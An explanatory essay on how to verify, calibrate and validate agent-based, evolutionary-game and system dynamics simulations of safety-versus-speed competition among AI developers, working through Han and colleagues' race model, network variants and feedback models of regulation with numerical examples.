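# Validating agent-based simulations of competition in AI development

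## What these simulations are and what validation means

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which separate decision-makers follow rules, and their interactions produce the overall pattern. The economist Thomas Schelling built an early version by hand in 1971, using coins on graph paper, to show how mild preferences about neighbours can lead a town's residents to sort themselves into separate districts. More recently, researchers have used this method and related ones to study the companies and states that build advanced AI. The simulated developers compete for customers, capital and computing power, and decide each round how much to spend on safety, for instance on testing a system before release. Validation means checking whether such a model is accurate enough for its intended use.

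### The question, and why anyone simulates it

The simulations address whether competition leads developers to cut safety work and which policies would change that. The usual worry is that if precautions take time, a developer that skips them finishes first, so its rivals must skip them too or lose. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this worry as a small mathematical game. In most of the cases they worked out, adding another team raises the danger.

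Different assumptions can produce a different result. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a provider that sells access to its AI model to other firms. Those firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally raises the provider's investment in safety. The two results are compatible because AI developers compete in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whereas their customers compete in the market model. A government deciding whether to encourage mergers would want to know which model better describes the industry it regulates. In the market model, audits and fines raise safety investment without public money but reduce profits and may slow adoption, while subsidies raise both safety investment and profits at taxpayers' expense.

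Data on competition in AI development are limited. There is only one history to study, it includes few developers, and they disclose little about how they divide their budgets. Nobody can rerun the last ten years with twice as many companies, or with a fine in place from the start. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives the lack of accessible data as the reason for modelling the race at all. More generally, Law (2022), in *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models*, describes a simulation as a surrogate for experiments on the real system that would be disruptive, too expensive or impossible.

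A laboratory game is the closest thing to the missing experiment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This is evidence about how people play such a game, but it doesn't establish whether the boards of large companies behave the same way.

### A game solved on paper, and three kinds of simulation

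The simulations are easiest to understand by comparison with a game that needs no computer. Suppose two developers each have a budget of 1. Each puts a share s into safety and the rest, 1 − s, into speed. Each also has a capability that neither side knows in advance, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. The developer with the higher sum of capability and speed finishes first. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a developer does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Except for the budget framing, this is the game of Armstrong and colleagues, in the version where no developer knows anyone's capability.

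If one developer moves a small amount ε from safety to speed, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the move also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(2e). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. If the formula gives more than 1, the equilibrium is at s = 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, each developer spends half its budget on safety and the chance of disaster is one half.

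The algebra gives only the end point. Armstrong and colleagues remark that one could use a dynamic process "rather than rushing straight to the Nash equilibrium", and an agent-based model is such a process. In a simple version, each developer chooses the safety share that would serve it best if its rival repeated its last choice. If both start at full safety, with μ and e still at 1, their shares run 1, 0.82, 0.70, 0.62, 0.57, and keep falling towards 0.50. The end point is the same as in the algebra, but the model also gives the shares along the way. If the race ends after two rounds, 70 per cent of the budget is still going to safety.

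The rule that developers follow strongly affects the result. Suppose that, instead of calculating how much to spend on safety, each developer spends 90 per cent of what the other spent in the previous round. After ten rounds, both spend about 35 per cent of their initial amount, and spending keeps falling towards zero even though the prize and the risks have not changed. A simulation adds little when there are only two identical developers. It becomes useful when developers differ in wealth, customers switch between them and investors follow the leader, because the algebra soon becomes unmanageable.

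A system dynamics model tracks aggregate quantities (stocks) that flows raise or lower, where the flows depend on one another through feedback loops. It would combine the two developers, so one stock might be the industry's total capability and another its backlog of unsolved safety problems. Spending on speed adds to capability, which brings in revenue that pays for more speed. New capabilities also lengthen the backlog, safety spending shortens it, and an accident may push the share spent on safety back up. A model of this kind is good at representing delays and overshoots, which a static equilibrium leaves out. It can't represent one developer falling behind and panicking, because it doesn't track developers individually.

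In an evolutionary game model, players copy strategies that earn more more often than those that earn less, so each strategy's share of the population changes over time. For example, a population might contain a hundred developers, some of which always put half their budget into safety and some of which put in nothing. They race in pairs and compare earnings, and the poorer ones tend to imitate the richer. They don't have to work out a best reply, as players of the game on paper do. Han and colleagues built their model this way, with developers that always take precautions, developers that never do, and developers that start safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

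The newest variant is still an agent-based model, but it replaces the written decision rule with a prompt. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), large language models play the companies. Each round, every company chooses Safe or Unsafe before learning the others' choices. Safe moves it forward one step at a cost, while Unsafe moves it one and a half steps and raises its risk of a setback. The players do not know how many rounds the race will last.

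### Verification, calibration and validation

The vocabulary for judging such models is older than the models and inconsistent. In *The Folding Star*, a study of what validity means in system dynamics, Lane (1995) listed terms that writers on simulation had used for validity, including "plausible", "convincing" and "legitimate". In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) found ecologists using "verification" for what others called calibration, and one who had given up both "verification" and "validation" as hopeless.

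*Terminology for model credibility* (SCS Technical Committee on Model Credibility, 1979) distinguishes between reality, a conceptual model (the equations or verbal description meant to describe reality) and a computerized model (the program). These distinctions have lasted fairly well. The committee, part of the Society for Computer Simulation, wanted definitions that would work for social systems with ill-defined data as well as for physical systems.

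Verification means checking that the program does what its designers specified in the conceptual model. In the example, they specified that both developers choose at the same moment. Suppose the programmer instead updates the first developer and then lets the second react to the new figure. Round one then ends with shares of 0.82 and 0.70 instead of 0.82 for both. The run still settles at 0.50, so someone who checked only the final number against the formula would miss the error. They would have to follow the choices step by step to catch it. Rykiel distinguishes mechanical errors, which are a matter of debugging, from logical errors, which are harder to find, and notes that some errors appear only in rare circumstances.

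Calibration means choosing parameter values so that the model's output agrees with observations. Suppose the program is now correct and two real developers each spend 30 per cent of their budget on safety. The modeller needs μ/(2e) = 0.3, so sets μ to 0.6 and e to 1. This fits the observations perfectly, but so would setting μ to 0.3 and e to 0.5, a simple example of what modellers call equifinality. The perfect fit is also unremarkable, because the modeller chose the values to produce it.

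Validation means testing whether the model is accurate enough for a stated purpose. Trucano, Swiler and colleagues (2006) distinguish it from calibration in *Calibration, validation, and sensitivity analysis*. Calibration adjusts parameters to maximise agreement with a set of data, whereas validation compares the model with data to measure how much to trust its predictions. The data used for validation should have played no role in developing the model, a requirement that UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, includes in its definition.

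Suppose a third developer enters the market. The equilibrium share becomes μ/(3e), which is 0.20, so the modeller predicts a cut in safety spending. But suppose the developers instead raise their share to 0.35, because their business customers have started to compete with one another and will pay for a safer product. The program was correct and the calibration exact, but the model still fails to predict what happens when a rival enters, because it left out competition among the customers.

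Passing validation also has limits. Rykiel points out that a model's output can match observation even if its internal structure is wrong, and that modellers must validate a model again when the context changes. Some philosophers and earth scientists go further and argue that no one can validate a model of an open system, one whose surroundings the modeller cannot fully know.

### Accurate enough, for what and where

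*Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) sets out the standard practical approach to validation, which is to check a model's assumptions, program, data and finally its output. The check on output is called operational validation. A model passes if its output is accurate enough for the intended purpose across the whole domain in which people intend to apply it.

Both conditions affect whether a model counts as valid. Suppose a model predicts that safety spending will fall from 0.30 to 0.20 after the third developer enters, and it falls to 0.25. The prediction is accurate enough for an official who only needs to know whether new entry lowers safety spending, but not for one who has to size a subsidy and can tolerate an error of only 0.02. The domain matters too, because a test with two and three developers does not cover a market of twenty or a race between states.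 Sargent therefore wants validity decided separately for each question. He also wants the acceptable range of accuracy set before modelling starts or very soon after, since modellers may otherwise be tempted to accept whatever accuracy the model reaches. He assigns the risk of rejecting a valid model to the builder and the risk of accepting an invalid one to the user, and thinks the second risk must be kept small.

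How well a model can be validated depends on whether the system is observable, meaning that someone can collect data on how it behaves. High confidence in a model usually requires comparing it with the system under several different sets of conditions, and usually cannot be achieved without observations (Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub, 2016, *A Tutorial on the Operational Validation of Simulation Models*). Law contrasts a model of a neighbourhood bank, which is fairly easy to validate because people can observe the bank, with a model of a naval weapon's effectiveness in 2035, which is virtually impossible to validate completely because nobody knows where the battle will be or what the enemy will bring.

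AI competition seems closer to the naval case, though it doesn't match it fully. Prices, funding rounds and release dates are public, but the safety share, which the whole example depends on, mostly isn't.

Modellers have a range of tests to choose from. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, sort them along two lines. Internal tests examine the model by itself, and external tests bring in something from outside it, such as data, experts or well-known social patterns. Subjective tests rest on somebody's judgement, objective ones on a calculation or a statistical comparison. Applied to the two developers, the four combinations look like this:

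| | Subjective | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal** | Watch a run round by round and ask whether the choices make sense | Vary μ and e and record how far the safety share moves (sensitivity analysis) |
| **External** | Ask people who have worked for AI developers whether the choices look reasonable | Compare simulated safety shares with real spending figures that played no part in calibration |

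Internal tests can expose a broken model. For example, if e is 0, neither developer minds losing, so both should put everything into safety. If they do anything else, the program is wrong. But a model can pass every internal test without resembling any real industry. Experts can compare the model with the real world, though their judgements depend on what they already believe. Tests that are both external and objective provide the strongest evidence, but they require the missing data. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 social simulations that use language models as agents and found that many relied only on subjective judgements of how believable the behaviour was. They thought that even the most rigorous validation they found did not adequately establish operational validity.

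### Credibility

Law calls a model credible if the decision-maker and other key people on the project accept it and its results as correct, whether or not it is valid. In his examples, a valid model may lack credibility because the decision-maker does not understand its assumptions or disagrees with them, and an invalid model may be credible because an impressive 3-D animation hides its bad assumptions.

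Definitions of credibility differ in how much evidence they require. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, tie credibility to independent evidence, though they concede that any assessment of it is subjective. Law's definition requires only acceptance. The looser sense, in which credibility means confidence that the evidence may or may not support, is more useful here because it leaves open whether that confidence is justified.

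Law lists five things that help make a model credible: the decision-maker's understanding of and agreement with its assumptions, a demonstration that the modellers have verified and validated it, the decision-maker's involvement and sense of ownership, the modellers' reputation, and a compelling animation. Only the demonstration concerns testing. On involvement, Sargent likewise observes that letting users decide whether a model is valid helps its credibility.

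Involvement can also improve the model. Law describes a meeting at which experts on a transportation system reviewed a model's written assumptions one by one and found a significant percentage of them wrong. The modellers collected better information and corrected the document before a second meeting. The experts presumably came to trust the model more, and with good reason. But people can also gain trust from a pleasant meeting that corrects nothing, so their increased trust is not in itself evidence that the model improved. Testing that requires comparing the model's output with observations both before and after the meeting.

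## Race models in which successful strategies spread

Later simulations have built on Han and colleagues' race model. The model is small enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows which assumptions its policy recommendations depend on.

### The rules of the race

Two developers race through W rounds for a prize B, which represents supremacy in some field of AI. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Following them reduces its payoff by c and keeps its speed at 1. Its speed rises to s if it ignores them, so a developer that always does so finishes in W/s rounds. With s = 1.5, it finishes a 100-round race in 67 rounds.

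The two developers also earn money during the race. Each round, they divide a market payoff b in proportion to their speeds. If a developer ignores precautions, someone finds out with probability p_fo. Customers then drop its product, so it earns nothing that round, and a careful rival collects all of b.

Ignoring precautions can also cause a setback that wipes out all the developer's gains, including the prize. The probability of this setback is p_r if the developer never takes precautions and p_r/2 if it ignores them half the time.

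| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main runs |
|---|---|---|
| W | Rounds needed to win | 100 (short race) or 1,000,000 (long race) |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| b | Market income per round, shared | 4 |
| c | Cost of precautions per round | 1 |
| s | Speed without precautions | 1.5, or varied |
| p_r | Probability of a setback | Varied from 0 to 1 |
| p_fo | Probability of detection per round | Varied from 0 to 1 |
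| β | Strength of imitation | 0.1 |
| Z | Number of developers in the population | 100 |

Each developer follows one of three strategies: Always Safe, Always Unsafe, or Conditionally Safe, which starts safe and then copies its rival's moves. From time to time, one developer compares its average earnings with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earns. If β is 0, the probability is always 0.5. At β = 0.1, a developer earning 50 copies one earning 60 with probability 0.73, and one earning 80 with probability 0.95. By chance, a developer sometimes copies one that earns less.

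Developers also sometimes try a new strategy at random. Han and colleagues assume that this is so rare that the population settles on one strategy before any developer tries another, which then either dies out or takes over. The model's output is the share of time that the population spends on each strategy over the long run. A frequency of 90 per cent for Always Unsafe therefore means that the whole industry cuts corners 90 per cent of the time, not that nine in ten companies are cutting corners today.

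### Two thresholds for a short race

In a race of 100 rounds the prize is worth 100 per round, against a market income of 4, so the market income hardly matters. Counting only the prize, and setting s to 1.5 and p_r to 0.6, a developer's average earnings per round are:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer** | 60 | 30 |

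Two safe developers finish together and split the prize, earning 50 each per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize in 67 rounds, which is worth 150 per round, but has only a 40% chance of keeping it, so it earns 60 per round on average. Two unsafe developers split the 150 and face the same risk, so each averages 30. Developers therefore earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe, but the unsafe strategy spreads because it earns more than the safe one against either kind of rival.

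The threshold 1 − 1/s compares an industry in which every developer is safe with one in which every developer is unsafe. Switching the whole industry from safe to unsafe multiplies everyone's earnings by s, because the prize arrives sooner, and by 1 − p_r, because of setbacks. The industry therefore does better safe when s(1 − p_r) < 1, or equivalently when p_r > 1 − 1/s.

The threshold 1 − 1/(3s) comes from comparing what the two strategies earn in an industry split evenly between them. A safe developer gets half a prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets a whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total, and gets it s times as fast. Safety earns more only if setbacks more than cancel that advantage, which requires p_r to be above the threshold. Game theorists call the strategy that earns more in an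 evenly split industry risk-dominant. In a large population, imitation moves the industry towards that strategy more easily than away from it.

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the region above 0.78 the compliance zone. Precautions are best for the group there and spread without intervention, so a regulator has little to do beyond perhaps helping developers learn faster. The dilemma zone is between 0.33 and 0.78. The group would do better there if everyone took precautions, but imitation leads everyone to skip them, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation that enforces precautions. In the innovation zone, below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and is also better for the group, and they warn that enforcing precautions would destroy value. A regulator would need to know which zone it is in, but it couldn't tell the dilemma zone from the innovation zone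 by watching developers, because they all skip precautions in both.

Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff of the developers in the race, which excludes harm to anyone else. If a setback also does harm worth ten times the prize to people outside the race, the lower threshold becomes (1 − 1/s)/11, and with s = 1.5 it falls from 0.33 to 0.03. Most of the innovation zone then becomes part of the dilemma zone, where the advice is to regulate developers rather than leave them alone.

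A version of the model in which a setback also hurts the rival gave the same two thresholds for the short race. This is limited evidence of robustness, because a safe developer that has lost the race has only its small market income to lose, so sharing the damage with it changes almost nothing.

The upper threshold also depends on the assumption that developers imitate one another. At p_r = 0.7, an unsafe developer earns 45 against a safe rival, less than the 50 it would earn by being safe. Developers that calculated their best reply could therefore keep a safe industry safe at this value, and at any p_r above 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 in the example. Between 0.67 and 0.78, the dilemma exists because developers imitate, so a regulator who thought that company boards calculate their best reply would draw the zone differently.

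Adding developers widens the dilemma zone. When each race has five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, while the lower one stays at 0.33. Having more developers makes it more likely that at least one is unsafe and wins the prize.

Detection has almost no effect on a short race, because a developer that is caught loses that round's market income but can still win the prize. Han and colleagues also tried a longer punishment that took away income from later rounds, and the result for short races was the same. A regulator can learn little about inspections in general from this result, because an inspection that could disqualify a developer from the prize would change the payoffs.

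*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study by the same team, therefore lets a safe developer slow down an unsafe rival, though doing so also slows the safe developer. If this punishment can bring both to a standstill, safety spreads throughout the dilemma zone, because an unsafe developer gains nothing against a rival that punishes it. Punishment can also suppress risk-taking where it is beneficial. Rewarding safe developers avoids this problem in several scenarios.

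### The long race reverses the advice

When the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers earn almost all their income from the market. Speed no longer determines whether the group does better when developers are safe or unsafe. Two safe developers each earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 per round, while two unsafe developers that are never caught each earn 2(1 − p_r). The group therefore does better with safe developers only if p_r is above 0.5.

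If unsafe developers are caught in 60 per cent of rounds, two unsafe developers each earn 1.28 before setbacks, and the boundary for the group drops to 0.22. But safe developers also collect the whole market whenever an unsafe rival is caught, so with these numbers Always Safe beats Always Unsafe in an evenly split industry even if p_r is 0. When p_r is below 0.22, precautions therefore spread even though the developers would earn more without them.

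This is also a dilemma zone, but here Han and colleagues recommend promoting risk-taking, for instance by monitoring less, which is the opposite of their recommendation for the short race. Where the risk of a setback is high, they find that an intermediate level of monitoring gives the highest welfare.

Safety can look excessive in this version because precautions cost money every round, the market pays out the same total whether products are safe or not, and being careful only helps a developer avoid its own setbacks and detection. In an industry whose customers pay more for a safe product, b would rise with safety and the boundary would move. I would not take the long-race advice to a regulator before establishing whether customers pay more for safety.

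### Developers on an uneven network

In the original model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) places the developers on a network instead. Each developer races only against its neighbours, adds up its earnings from those races, and copies only neighbours. To keep the comparison simple, the model includes only two strategies, Always Safe and Always Unsafe.

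On a square grid, where every developer has four neighbours, the results changed little. They changed more on scale-free networks, in which most developers have a few links and a handful of hubs have very many. These networks had 1,000 developers with an average of four links each. In the short race, precautions now survived in much of the dilemma zone, though not all of it, and the effect was stronger when a developer's neighbours also tended to be neighbours of each other. In the long race, scale-free networks produced more risk-taking where it benefited the group, and occasionally where it did not.

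Hubs, the most connected developers, account for much of this. In the short race, Cimpeanu and colleagues found that hubs tend to behave safely and lead others to do the same. When they fixed the most connected developers to safe behaviour, unsafe development fell sharply in the dilemma zone and more slowly in the innovation zone. In the long race, fixing only the largest hub was enough to make all 1,000 developers safe in most runs, even where the group would have earned more by taking risks. They conclude that a regulator might do well to focus on a few influential developers.

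That conclusion depends on how the model counts earnings. A hub with forty neighbours runs forty races and adds up the proceeds, so it can become far richer than its neighbours, who then copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, the results were nearly the same as in the even population. They also acknowledge that nobody can be sure what the real network of AI developers looks like. The frontier has only a few developers, so it is doubtful that a pattern that needs hundreds of small players around each hub applies to them.

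### Race games solved on paper

Like Han and colleagues, Armstrong and colleagues find that more competitors usually make a short race more dangerous, although the developers in their older game calculate an equilibrium instead of imitating one another. They also find that information about capability can increase the danger, a result Han and colleagues' model cannot produce because its developers do not differ in ability. With two teams, and μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when each team knows its own capability, and is still two thirds when each team also knows the other's. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut safety.

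The rule about competitors also has an exception. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 10), the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so the industry reaches AGI sooner and faces a higher risk of catastrophe once it does.

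They also find a critical market size. When the number of firms exceeds it, the expected payoff to the firm that reaches AGI changes from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI closer. It also raises the risk of catastrophe if the market is above the same critical size, but below that size it can lower the risk, because firms put enough of the extra resources into safety. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market and increase it in a concentrated one. To predict a cap's effect, a regulator would have to know the critical size for the actual industry, which depends on how much firms value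 winning and how likely they think catastrophe is.

In an earlier paper, one of the same economists reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a game in which the worst case is two developers, and adding more makes them less reckless. Every developer in the game ends up with a product and competes with it, and the least restrained one determines the risk for all. Loosening restraints improves a developer's chance of winning, but a small improvement is less likely to change who wins when there are more rivals.

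Polborn notes that even this result depends on the prize being fairly small compared with the loss from catastrophe. His equilibrium formula implies that going from two developers to three reduces recklessness only if the developer most eager to win values victory less than it fears catastrophe, and increases recklessness if that developer values victory more.

Other solved games add the option to stop, which Han and colleagues leave out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the firms get ahead of it. When the firms are level with each other, both can pause in equilibrium if they are not too far ahead of safety research, but they race if they are further ahead. Faster safety research favours pausing, but an equilibrium in which both firms always race can still exist even when safety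 research nearly keeps pace with development.

### Using one model to test another

Cimpeanu and colleagues checked their simulation against the earlier algebra. They first ran it with everyone connected to everyone, the case the formulas cover, and found that the frequency of unsafe development agreed with the predicted thresholds over a grid of values for s and p_r. When the results changed on other networks, they could therefore attribute the difference to the network with some confidence.

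This step, which they describe as validating the analytical results, is closer to verification because it shows that the program and the algebra implement the same rules. It can catch a wrong payoff or a faulty copying rule. But the formulas are approximations, so a correct program's results should differ slightly from them. The threshold of 0.78, for example, ignores market income. With that income included and a detection probability of 0.5, the exact figure is 0.77. A modeller who expected a perfect match might look for an error that isn't there.

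A comparison tests only the parts of a model that it uses. Han and colleagues state that the risk of a setback grows with how often a developer ignores precautions. Yet their payoff table assigns no such risk to a Conditionally Safe developer facing an Always Unsafe one, although it ignores precautions in every round after the first. According to later papers in the family, the risk depends on the winner's omissions, which would exempt the Conditionally Safe developer because it finishes just behind.

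The risk assigned to Conditionally Safe matters in the long race. Without detection, Conditionally Safe beats Always Unsafe once p_r exceeds 0.25 under the published table. If both strategies carried the same risk, this threshold would be 0.5. Safety also becomes better for the group at 0.5, so the dilemma between the two strategies would disappear. The network simulation could not have shown this because it left out Conditionally Safe.

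The network paper prints both long-race conditions with the inequality sign reversed, although the surrounding text gives the right direction. Someone who rebuilt the model from the formulas alone would get the long-race results backwards, but comparing the rebuilt model with the original algebra would reveal the error immediately.

Agreement between models is much weaker support for a result when the models share the assumption in doubt. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) says that existing models of the AI race largely assume that the winner takes all, whereas several AI products may coexist and developers may cooperate on safety testing. Running a winner-takes-all race on a grid, on a network and in algebra checks the programming but doesn't test this assumption. If second place is profitable, all three versions will exaggerate the pressure to cut corners on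 safety.

Disagreement between models can be more useful than agreement. Polborn's game and the later one he wrote with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda have opposite results on whether more competitors are dangerous, because they make different assumptions about what the first finisher gains and what firms give up for speed. A researcher can learn from this what to find out about the industry before advising on mergers, but not which game is right, since comparing models doesn't involve observing a real developer.

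### Which numbers anyone measured

None of the values in Han and colleagues' main runs comes from measurements of AI companies. They set c = 1, b = 4 and B = 10,000 without giving an empirical source, though their two short-race thresholds do not depend on these values. They explored ranges for p_r, p_fo and s, which is reasonable when the true values are unknown. For W, they cite surveys of AI experts only to show that expectations about timing vary widely, which is why they study both a short and a long race.

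The results for the long race depend more heavily on the chosen parameter values. Without detection, the group does better taking precautions when the risk exceeds 2c/b, where c is the cost of precautions per round. Reducing c from 1 to 0.5 lowers this threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, so for risks between those values the model now favours precautions instead of risk-taking.

The imitation strength β arguably has the strongest empirical basis of the models' parameters. Cimpeanu and colleagues set it to 1, citing laboratory experiments on how people copy one another, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* compares a fitted evolutionary model with the choices of people playing a version of the race. But β multiplies a difference in earnings, so its meaning depends on the units used for earnings. At β = 1, a developer earning 50 copies one earning 60 with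 a probability above 0.9999, compared with 0.73 at β = 0.1. Modellers therefore need to convert the units before applying an estimate of β from a game played for small sums to a race for a prize of 10,000.

The solved games also rely on assumed values. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which examines when self-interest could lead two states to accept a moratorium, assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) draws more on data. It divides the pressure to race into parts due to impatience, the danger that each developer imposes on the others, and the contest for the prize, and it computes the size of each part for a calibrated period of rapid AI progress.

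## Feedback models of capability, safety and the spread of computing power

Feedback models include effects that the race models leave out, such as an accident leading to a new law or a developer using higher earnings to buy more chips. In the race models, conditions stay the same for as long as the race lasts.

### Four loops around AI regulation

In 2026, a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, built a system dynamics model of AI governance with three layers. The bottom layer, Reality, contains the technology and the market. These cause present harms and the risk of future ones, which make up the middle layer, Perception. Both feed into the top layer, Response, where public concern, activism and industry lobbying shape domestic and international regulation. Regulation then limits the growth of capability in the bottom layer.

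Four main loops run through the layers. Capability reinforces itself, because each advance provides better research tools and attracts investment. Safety research also gains better tools and more advanced systems to study, but has to keep up with systems that are becoming harder to control. When capability outpaces control, it causes harm, which leads to public grievance and then to regulation that slows capability down. In the fourth loop, activists speed up the path from harm to regulation, while vested interests obstruct it.

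Every quantity runs on a scale from 0 to 1. For capability, 1 means full AGI, the point at which many of the model's assumptions break down. The scales let the team include things that have no unit, such as public grievance, but the team then has to judge how much regulation a grievance of 0.4 leads to. The model also has to treat sudden events as continuous. It uses an incident rate instead of individual disasters, so it can't show a single well-publicised disaster quickly changing the politics.

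The team began with causal stories, which are plain-English accounts of how one thing leads to another. Some members looked for research that supported or contradicted the stories, while others drew the stories as maps. The team then settled on one map and turned it into equations. Turning "accidents make the public angry" into an equation, for example, requires deciding how much grievance a given rate of accidents adds and how quickly people forget. The team went back to the research when it struggled to be this specific or when the equations gave unreasonable results. It included a quantity in the model only if the quantity helped complete a loop in one of the stories.

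The team treats the explicit causal structure as its main product and uses the simulated curves mainly as a consistency check. If a curve looks implausible, the team reconsiders the logic behind it, which can expose real mistakes, such as a missing limit on growth. But after enough revisions the curves will look plausible to the team whether or not the model is right, so their plausibility is weak evidence for the model.

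The team postponed sensitivity analysis because it had limited time and tools. Users can change a setting and watch the result, but the team has not worked out which settings its conclusions depend on. It expects results that require precise settings to be a sign of modelling error, but a small submodel of its own shows that this isn't always true.

### Whether regulation catches up

The submodel contains a capacity that feeds on itself, such as AI capability, and a limiter that holds it back, such as regulation. The team described its behaviour in words. The equations here are a reconstruction from that description and may differ from the team's own. If C is the capacity, L the limiter and G = C − L the gap between them, then:

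dC/dt = aG

dL/dt = kG

dG/dt = (a − k)G

The constant a is the rate at which the gap adds to capacity, and k is the rate at which society turns the gap into regulation. The third equation follows from the other two. If k is smaller than a, the gap grows exponentially and so does capacity. If k is larger, the gap closes and capacity levels off, and if the two are equal, capacity grows in a straight line. With a = 0.5 and a gap of 1 at the start, capacity grows by these amounts:

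| Growth in capacity after | k = 0.4 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 10 years | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| 20 years | 31.9 | 4.3 |
| 30 years | 95.4 | 4.8 |

With k = 0.6, total growth never exceeds 5. After the first year, however, the two paths differ by only about 10 per cent, and it would be hard to measure AI capability precisely enough to tell them apart. Near the threshold, the outcome is even more sensitive to k. Growth is unlimited when k is 0.49 and levels off at 50 when k is 0.51. This sensitivity comes from the threshold, not from an error in the equations.

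According to the team, only the ratio of k to a affects the shape of the curve, while everything else changes its scale. But the scale can matter more to a policymaker. Suppose capability starts at 0.1 on the main model's scale and the limiter starts at 0. Capability levels off at 0.6 when k = 0.6, but at 1.35, which is beyond full AGI, when k = 0.54.

The reconstruction assumes that regulation responds immediately. In the full model, an advance in AI leads to a law through many steps, each with its own loss and delay. If regulation responds to the gap as it was four years earlier, with k still at 0.6, the gap grows from 1 to 7.4 before any new regulation arrives. It reaches 37 after eight years and keeps growing, even though k is larger than a. With a one-year delay, capability levels off at the same height as with no delay. This supports the team's suggestion that transparency laws could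 matter more than their light requirements imply, provided they greatly shorten a government's response time.

If each of five steps passes on 80 per cent of the pressure for regulation, only about a third gets through. The team therefore thinks it even more important to find steps that amplify the pressure, such as the public overreacting to an incident or politicians acting before voters demand it.

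### A lead that pays for itself

The AI Safety Camp model treats capability as a single total, so it can't represent one country pulling ahead of another. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models competition between two blocs to examine when an early lead in AGI fades and when it keeps growing. The model leaves out safety, assuming that AGI works reliably and stays under control.

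The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI technology, the extent of its deployment, and the amount of hardware available to run it. In the model, AI can do any work a person can, so deploying more of it is like adding workers. If hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, the technology and deployment gaps multiply together. A leader with technology twice as good and twice the effective workforce per person then has four times the follower's income per person.

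The reinvestment loop begins with that extra income. The leader spends some of it on hardware, which allows it to deploy more AI. Experience from deployment improves the technology, and better technology raises income again. Working against the loop, each lead tends to fade as the follower copies, buys and builds. When hardware is the bottleneck and investment adjusts quickly, a lead that would otherwise fade sustains itself if

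βμ > d₁(d₂ − μ)

where β is how strongly deployment improves technology, μ is how strongly extra income feeds into hardware, and d₁ and d₂ are the yearly rates at which the technology and hardware leads fade. Suppose both leads fade at a rate of 0.2, which halves them in about three and a half years. If μ is 0.02, roughly equivalent in Sytsma's scaling to putting 2 per cent of GDP a year into AI infrastructure, β would have to exceed 1.8. Sytsma considers values only up to 1, so the lead fades. If μ is 0.1, the lead sustains itself once β exceeds 0.2. A lead in AGI can therefore become permanent without AI that improves itself, but only with very heavy investment.

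The numbers come from sources of very different quality:

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of capital | 7 to 12 per cent a year | National accounts |
| Yearly change in a technology lead | −0.30 to +0.50 | Ageing of past research at the lower end, speculation about self-improving AI at the upper |
| Yearly change in a deployment lead | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
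| Yearly change in a hardware lead | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| Effect of income on hardware (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 | Current cloud spending, up to wartime-scale mobilisation |
| Effect of deployment on technology (β) | 0 to 1 | No data |
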